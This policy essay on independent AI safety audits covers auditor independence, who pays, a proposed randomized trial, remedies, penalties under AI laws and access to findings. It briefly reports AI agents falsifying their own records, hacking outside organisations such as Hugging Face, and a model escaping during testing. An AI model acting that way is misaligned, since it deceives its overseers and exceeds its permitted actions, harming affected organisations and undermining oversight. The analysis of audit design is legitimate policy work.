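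The plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could have been chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator's penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70 per cent of cases when a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10 per cent when it exceeded a limit by less than half, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report.

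### Whether the result carries over to AI

The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so it is unclear how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If nobody checked the readings, an auditor on a generous flat fee could keep the money and skip the work. If checks were the only change, plants could still shop for a lenient auditor. The accuracy bonus has some separate evidence behind it, because the pollution that auditors reported jumped when the bonus began, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. Anyone who copied only the central fund, which is the easiest part to put in a law, might achieve very little.

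Duflo and colleagues believe that the same conflict of interest exists wherever the audited company hires the auditor, but they warn that their results may not apply to other industries. The conflict exists in AI, but the remedy would be harder to copy there, for several reasons.

Pollution readings are easier to check than AI audits. A second team can resample the same pipe with the same equipment, whereas a developer may have updated its model within ten days. A checker could still rerun a numerical test on a saved copy of the model, but two competent auditors might honestly disagree about whether a board supervises safety well enough. Repeating a whole AI audit would also cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so a checker would have to repeat only selected tests.

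Gujarat also had plenty of auditors. Forty-two firms worked in the first year of the experiment, and more wanted to take part than the researchers had plants for. In frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation, many of them in government institutes. In January 2026 they put METR's staff at 21 to 50 and Apollo Research's at 15 to 20. These groups also specialise, so a random draw could assign experts on deception to judge a test about pathogens. Auditors would have to be drawn from within each speciality, and some specialities might have only two to choose from. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn how a client works, and that would suit AI too.

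An AI evaluator also wants access from a developer, not only money. METR refuses payment from AI companies, but it still has to stay on good terms with them to be let in. Random assignment would relieve this pressure if the developer had to accept whichever auditor was drawn, as the plants did. Paying auditors from a neutral source would not relieve it if the developer still decided whom to admit.

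A company can mislead even an honest auditor by behaving better during the audit. Under both sets of rules, the Gujarat plants knew in advance when auditors were coming and could have run their pollution controls harder that day. An AI developer could likewise tighten its monitoring for the three weeks of an audit.

The experiment is strong evidence that auditors skew their reports in a company's favour when that company hires them, even if they risk losing their licence. It is weaker evidence that Gujarat's remedy would work for a handful of AI companies.

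### Auditors paid by results

An auditor can also be biased against the audited party when the holder of the audit right hires the auditor. Under a contingency fee, the auditor receives a share of whatever the audit recovers. If the share is 30 per cent, adding a doubtful $100,000 item to the claim could earn the auditor $30,000. The auditor also has no reason to look for errors whose correction would benefit the audited party.

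BARBRI's *Negotiating Audit Provisions in Software Licensing Agreements*, a description of a course for lawyers, says that outside auditors in software typically work for a share of the fees assessed for unlicensed use. ACC Docket adds that the professional standards for American accountants don't apply to these audits, so a customer can't count on those standards to restrain an accounting firm that exaggerates.

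Companies facing an audit therefore often insist on a ban on contingency fees. ACC Docket calls this a long-standing norm in other industries based on copyright and licences. Under the American rules for internet radio royalties (*Auditing payments and distributions* in the Code of Federal Regulations), the auditor must not be "retained on a contingency fee basis" and must look for overpayments as well as underpayments. The auditor must also review the draft findings with the audited company to correct factual errors, unless there is reason to suspect fraud and doing so would harm the investigation.

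Auditors who work for a percentage may also choose their targets badly. The Tax Executives Institute's *State and Local Tax Policy Statement* objects to governments using them to collect tax, partly because an auditor's other business relationships could influence which company it pursues. The institute represents corporate tax staff, who would rather face fewer audits, but the concern is reasonable. An AI evaluator that also advised one developer should not decide which of that developer's rivals to investigate.

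A ban on paying auditors by results makes audits harder for holders who can't pay in advance, such as the musicians whom California allows to pay that way. The federal rule also covers artists who want to audit SoundExchange's payments to them, so an artist who can't pay in advance would need SoundExchange's agreement to pay by results.

A safety audit usually recovers no money, so the nearest equivalent to paying the auditor a share of the recovery would be a fee for each fault found. That would work well when the auditor is trying to break through a model's safeguards, because a successful attack is easy to demonstrate. But it would be a bad way to pay for an overall verdict, because the auditor would earn more by calling a minor fault serious and nothing by reporting that the system was sound.

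A customer that holds the audit right may want a bad report for its own reasons, such as getting a discount. The holder therefore needs the power to start the audit, a say in its scope and access to the findings, but it doesn't need sole control over the choice of auditor. Giving up sole control would also make the findings harder for the developer to dismiss.

### Who could pay for AI audits

Donors and the developers themselves currently provide most of the money for outside assessment of AI. Brundage and colleagues discuss several alternatives in an appendix but recommend none, because there is so little evidence about how they perform. The main options are:

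| Who pays | Why it might work | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer | The company that creates the risk bears the cost | Auditors compete to please it |
| All developers, through a levy or pooled fund | No single developer controls an auditor's income | Whoever runs the fund can favour lenient auditors |
| Customers | They want to know whether the product is safe for them | Each can wait for another to pay |
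| Insurers | They lose money if they underestimate a risk | A gloomy report can justify a higher premium |
| Taxpayers | The audit can cover a developer with no customers | Budgets and priorities change with the government |
| Donors | The auditor takes no fee from anyone with a stake in the result | Donors can leave, and the developer can still refuse access |

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to pay the auditor, and most developers that hire auditors under the White House Accord will probably do this. Brundage and colleagues fear that competition for these contracts will turn audits into rubber stamps, as they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. They want standard terms of engagement, so that developers can't shop for a favourable auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors.

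The developer's money would influence an audit much less if the developer couldn't choose the auditor. A bank and a developer could list five acceptable evaluators in their contract and draw one by lot for each audit. The developer would pay a fixed fee into a separate account before work began and agree not to buy anything else from the evaluator for two years. It would then bear the whole cost without being able to reward a favorable report. This arrangement wouldn't require a new law or institution.

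A levy would do something similar for the whole industry, and Brundage and colleagues think that even a small one could pay for many more audits. A levy of 0.1 per cent of revenue would raise $500,000 from a developer with $500 million in sales, which is within their estimated cost range for an audit at the lowest assurance level. Deciding who spends the money is the difficult part. An industry body would answer to the companies being audited, and a government department might be in dispute with them. An independent board that drew auditors at random from an accredited list would have fewer opportunities to favour anyone.

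If customers pay for an audit voluntarily, those who don't contribute can still benefit from it. American cable and satellite companies that rebroadcast television programmes pay royalties into a fund at the Copyright Office, and the law provides for one auditor to act for all the copyright owners. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Verification of Statements of Account Submitted by Cable Operators and Satellite Carriers* (2014) records a complaint from film and television producers that owners who refused to help pay for an audit would still share in the money it recovered.

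Suppose ten owners have equal shares and a $60,000 audit recovers $300,000. If three owners split the bill, each of them gains $10,000 and each of the other seven gains $30,000. Every owner would prefer to be one of the seven, so the audit may never happen. The producers wanted cable companies to be able to settle directly with the owners who had paid for the audit. The Copyright Office refused, because the statute made the audit a service to all the owners.

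AI customers would have even more reason to avoid paying for audits. If fifteen banks pay to find a fault in a model and the developer repairs it, every other customer gets the safer model for free, even if the banks keep the report to themselves. A compulsory levy avoids this, as does a rule requiring every bank that uses the model to contribute.

Brundage and colleagues think insurers and regulators are especially worth considering as payers, because they have more reason than a developer to want an accurate audit. Governments can also fund a lot of expertise. The UK's AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, though its American counterpart has had far less.

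Donor funding has given evaluators useful independence from developers' fees, but donor-funded evaluators don't have to cover the whole industry. With limited staff, they tend to pick the systems that look riskiest or that will teach them the most. That is sensible for research, but a careless developer whose systems seem uninteresting could go without an audit for years.

For audits that a government requires, a levy combined with random selection of auditors and repeat checks looks like the best of these arrangements. In a private contract, having the developer pay a fixed fee and choosing the auditor at random from an agreed list would achieve much of the same result.

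### A trial that could settle it

There are too few frontier developers to repeat the Gujarat experiment on them. A trial could instead use 80 smaller companies that build products on AI models, divided at random into four groups:

| | No repeat checks | Repeat checks on a fifth of the tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company chooses its auditor | 20 companies | 20 companies |
| Organisers draw the auditor by lot | 20 companies | 20 companies |

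A common fund would pay every auditor the same fee, so differences in pay could not explain the results. The same audit firms should work in all four groups, which would separate the effect of the rules from the effect of firm quality. A second round could keep the best arrangement and vary who pays.

The organisers would also need to know what each auditor should have found. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist Rahman, in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. The researchers used repeat readings instead, because pollution varies by itself. Planted faults would suit AI better. With help from one or two engineers at each company, the organisers could remove a week of logs or weaken a filter on the copy being tested, without telling the managers who deal with the auditor. They could then count the planted faults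 that each auditor missed, and have a separate team check any other faults that the auditor reported.

If auditors chosen by the company missed more faults even when someone checked their work, that would be a strong reason to take the choice away from developers. If checking eliminated the difference, developers could keep auditors who already know their systems, and the money would be better spent on checking. If all four groups did equally well, the case against self-chosen auditors would be much weaker than the Gujarat experiment suggests. The trial should run for longer than two years, because auditors may need time to learn whose approval benefits them, and Duflo and colleagues worry that the checkers might eventually start colluding with the auditors.

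## What happens when an audit is refused or finds a breach

In Gujarat, honest audits mainly changed the behaviour of plants that risked a severe penalty. An AI developer will also take an audit more seriously if somebody can penalise it for a bad result or for refusing the audit.

### Remedies from royalty contracts

A royalty owner who finds a shortfall can claim the missing money, with interest if the contract or the law allows it, but a false safety claim leaves no missing sum to repay. Suppose a developer promises a bank that staff will review every alert about a misbehaving AI agent within a day, and an auditor finds that they miss two in five. Nobody can say how much of the bank's fee paid for those reviews, and if no agent did damage, the bank may be unable to prove a loss. The contract could instead fix a sum in advance, like the service credits suppliers give when they miss a target.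 A credit of a fifth of the year's fees would be easy to claim, though a court might refuse to enforce a sum wildly out of proportion to the bank's interest in having the alerts reviewed. The credit would still do nothing for people outside the contract whom the agents had put at risk.

Cost-shifting is easier to adapt, but a safety audit has no percentage shortfall to trigger it. Travers Smith suggests making the audited party pay for the audit if it finds "a material error or discrepancy". An AI contract could list what counts, such as a published test result that the auditor can't reproduce within an agreed margin, or a safeguard that the developer said was on but wasn't. The clause would matter more than in a royalty audit, because a safety audit recovers no money to cover its cost.

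Termination also carries over fairly well to AI contracts, because a customer can stop buying the model, though the model stays on sale to everybody else. The contract needs to name a materially false safety claim as a ground for termination, because the developer may otherwise argue that the service worked normally and the breach was minor. Musicians complained that their labels made a similar argument about unpaid royalties.

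These three remedies mostly depend on an audit having taken place. If the audited party refuses one, the holder can ask a court to order it, as the transport authority did with Thales. This could also work for a safety audit, though Travers Smith say such orders are generally hard to get. A developer could also retire the model and delete its logs before the case reached a judge, so the contract should require it to preserve both from the day it receives the audit request.

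When records are missing, a court may infer that they would have harmed the party that should have kept them. If a record label has lost one year's sales ledger in a royalty case, the court might estimate that year's sales from the years on either side. A court can't estimate what a model did in this way when safety logs are missing, but a contract could state that a test without complete logs counts as failed. Developers would object that logs can go missing innocently, and OpenAI's agents did falsify parts of their own records without the company's knowledge. The developer is still the only party that can protect the logs, so it seems fair to make it repeat the test or pay the credit. It would not be fair to treat the gap as proof of fraud.

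### What each holder can do

A customer can use all of these remedies if its contract includes them, but they apply only to that contract. An insurer can raise the premium or decline to renew.

An independent evaluator without a contractual right can usually only publish what it found or quit, and sometimes it can't do both. In METR's early 2026 pilot, a company could withdraw without explanation before it approved the use of its information. When the developer chooses the auditor, the developer's board can delay a release or dismiss an executive, but no outsider can force it to do either.

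A government has the most ways to respond. It can fine a developer, stop buying from it or demand its documents, without having signed anything. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation into the attack on Hugging Face in August 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence, at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). METR and Redwood, by contrast, had worked from the records that OpenAI agreed to share.

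California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 15 November. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) adds that the state accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims. The state still has to prove these allegations, but the case shows that a government can sue over safety claims it believes are false without having an audit right, at least after an incident has given it a reason to investigate.

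### Penalties under the AI laws

| Law | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | What a developer can be penalised for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois SB 315 | State attorney general only | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Skipping the yearly audit, false safety statements, breaking its own safety framework, missing reports |
| New York RAISE Act | State attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Statements that break the transparency rules, breaking its own framework, missing reports |
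| California SB 53 | State attorney general only | $1 million per violation | False safety statements, breaking its own framework, missing reports |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | 3 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Refusing access to a model, misleading or incomplete information, breaking the Act's other rules for these models |

The three American laws, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* and *California SB 53* (2025), are similar, but only the Illinois Act penalises a developer for skipping an audit. It would probably also penalise withholding records from the auditor, because it entitles the auditor to everything reasonably necessary for the audit. New York has a further penalty of $1,000 a day for developers that fail to file a disclosure statement or to correct a false one,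 according to the text published by the New York State Senate.

These fines are small for a frontier developer. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than an hour. The EU could fine it up to $300 million. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at their second assurance level costs about $1 million or more, so a developer required by Illinois to have an audit of that depth could skip the first one and pay no more in fines than it saved.

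An earlier version of California's law would have required independent audits from 2030 and set a maximum penalty of $10 million. Legislators dropped the audit requirement and cut the maximum penalty to $1 million in response to opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

The Illinois and California bans on false statements are also narrow. They cover statements about catastrophic risk and statements by large developers about following their own safety frameworks. The laws define catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A false claim that a model never reveals patients' records would probably fall outside both bans. So would a false statement made in good faith and on reasonable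 grounds. A developer could cite a friendly auditor's clean report as its reasonable grounds, which is another reason to care who chooses the auditor.

The EU's powers are much stronger and cover refusal directly. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a developer risks the full fine if it intentionally or negligently withholds access to a model that the Commission wants to evaluate. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows that access to include the model's weights and everything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market based on a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the law.

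Nobody yet knows how the Commission will use these powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce these rules. It has since been investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that hacked outside organisations. But Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes during testing. If it does not, the strongest enforcement powers in the table could not be used against the most serious incidents so far.

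### When a breach pays

A developer that weighs costs against benefits will make a false safety claim if it expects to come out ahead. The breach does not pay when

p × d × L > g

Here *p* is the chance that an audit takes place, *d* is the chance that the audit detects the breach, *L* is what the developer then loses, and *g* is what it gains from the breach.

In a hypothetical case, a developer gains $2 million by claiming to have run safety tests it skipped. The table shows its expected loss under different arrangements.

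| Arrangement | p | d | L | Expected loss | Does it deter? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good access | 0.5 | 0.6 | $10 million | $3 million | Yes |
| Restricted access | 0.5 | 0.3 | $10 million | $1.5 million | No |
| Restricted access, but an audit is certain | 1 | 0.3 | $10 million | $3 million | Yes |
| Good access, no penalty | 0.5 | 0.6 | $0 | $0 | No |
| A certain audit that never misses, small penalty | 1 | 1 | $1 million | $1 million | No |

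Halving the auditor's chance of finding the breach is enough to make cheating worthwhile. The contract could offset this with a penalty above about $13.3 million, or by making the audit certain, as a yearly legal duty roughly does. If *L* is zero, as it is under the White House Accord, which has no penalties, no amount of access deters the developer through this route. The last row uses California's maximum penalty for one violation, under which a developer with $2 million to gain from a single false statement would come out ahead even if the state were sure to catch it.

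The formula also explains why the musicians were so dissatisfied. If a label only has to repay what it withheld, *L* equals *g*, and underpaying is profitable unless the label is certain to be caught. If it settles for half that amount, it profits even more. Triple damages, which California's legislators dropped from their royalty bill, would have made underpaying unprofitable on average once the chance of being caught passed one in three.

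The formula leaves out reputation. A developer that sells to banks might lose far more from a published report of a false claim than from any of the American fines, so the row with no penalty is too pessimistic for such a developer. That row is about right for a developer that sells nothing or whose audit reports stay secret.

It also assumes that the developer knows about the breach. OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, so it never weighed a gain against a penalty. A penalty can push a company to look harder for its own faults, but a badly designed one can discourage it from looking. Cooley warns developers that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and advises them to review the role of legal privilege in their audits. An English court let Paddington redact privileged material, so a developer that put its most candid risk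 assessments into advice from its lawyers might be able to hide them from an auditor. Smaller penalties for faults that a company reports promptly would weaken the incentive to avoid finding or disclosing them.

The most serious omission is irreversible harm. A developer can't lose more than it owns, so the damage could exceed the largest possible *L*. A penalty that deters nine developers out of ten may be good enough for royalties, but not if the tenth developer's model helps somebody release a pathogen. For such risks, the holder needs the power to block the model's release until the audit is finished. The Commission's urgent powers come close to this, and a government buyer could write a similar condition into its contract.

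### Who may read the findings

None of these remedies works if the party entitled to use it never sees the audit report. The auditors that companies hire under the White House Accord will report to a board committee, so even a customer with a strong termination clause might never learn that it had grounds to use it.

In Illinois, only the attorney general can seek the penalty, but may have to decide whether to sue without seeing the most important parts of the audit report. The Act requires the developer to send the state only a redacted copy, although Cooley's summary suggests that the state receives the report itself. Officials who ask for more still get a redacted version. The developer may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full report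 for as long as a frontier model is in use and five years afterwards, so an investigator with a subpoena could ask for it.

Customers and the public can read the same redacted report, because the developer must publish it, but they can't sue under the Act. They keep any other legal rights they have. If a hospital's contract required the developer to follow its own published safety framework, the hospital could use the state's audit as evidence in a claim, without having to demand or pay for an audit itself.

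The European Commission can see everything, but it must keep business secrets confidential, so its evidence may never reach the developer's customers. A company that builds products on someone else's model can still lodge a complaint. If that complaint starts a case, the Commission must hear the company's views before closing the case.

An auditor who finds a breach may also be unable to report it. The Illinois and California laws protect certain employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks, but California's legislators removed contractors from that protection, and the Illinois definition covers only employees. An outside evaluator who broke a confidentiality agreement to warn the attorney general would need protection from some other law.

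An audit clause can avoid most of this without publishing secrets. It could require the auditor to send a short notice of any breach to everyone who holds a remedy for it, stating which promise the developer broke, when, and how seriously. The technical evidence could stay in the full report, which a court or regulator could inspect if the developer disputed the notice.
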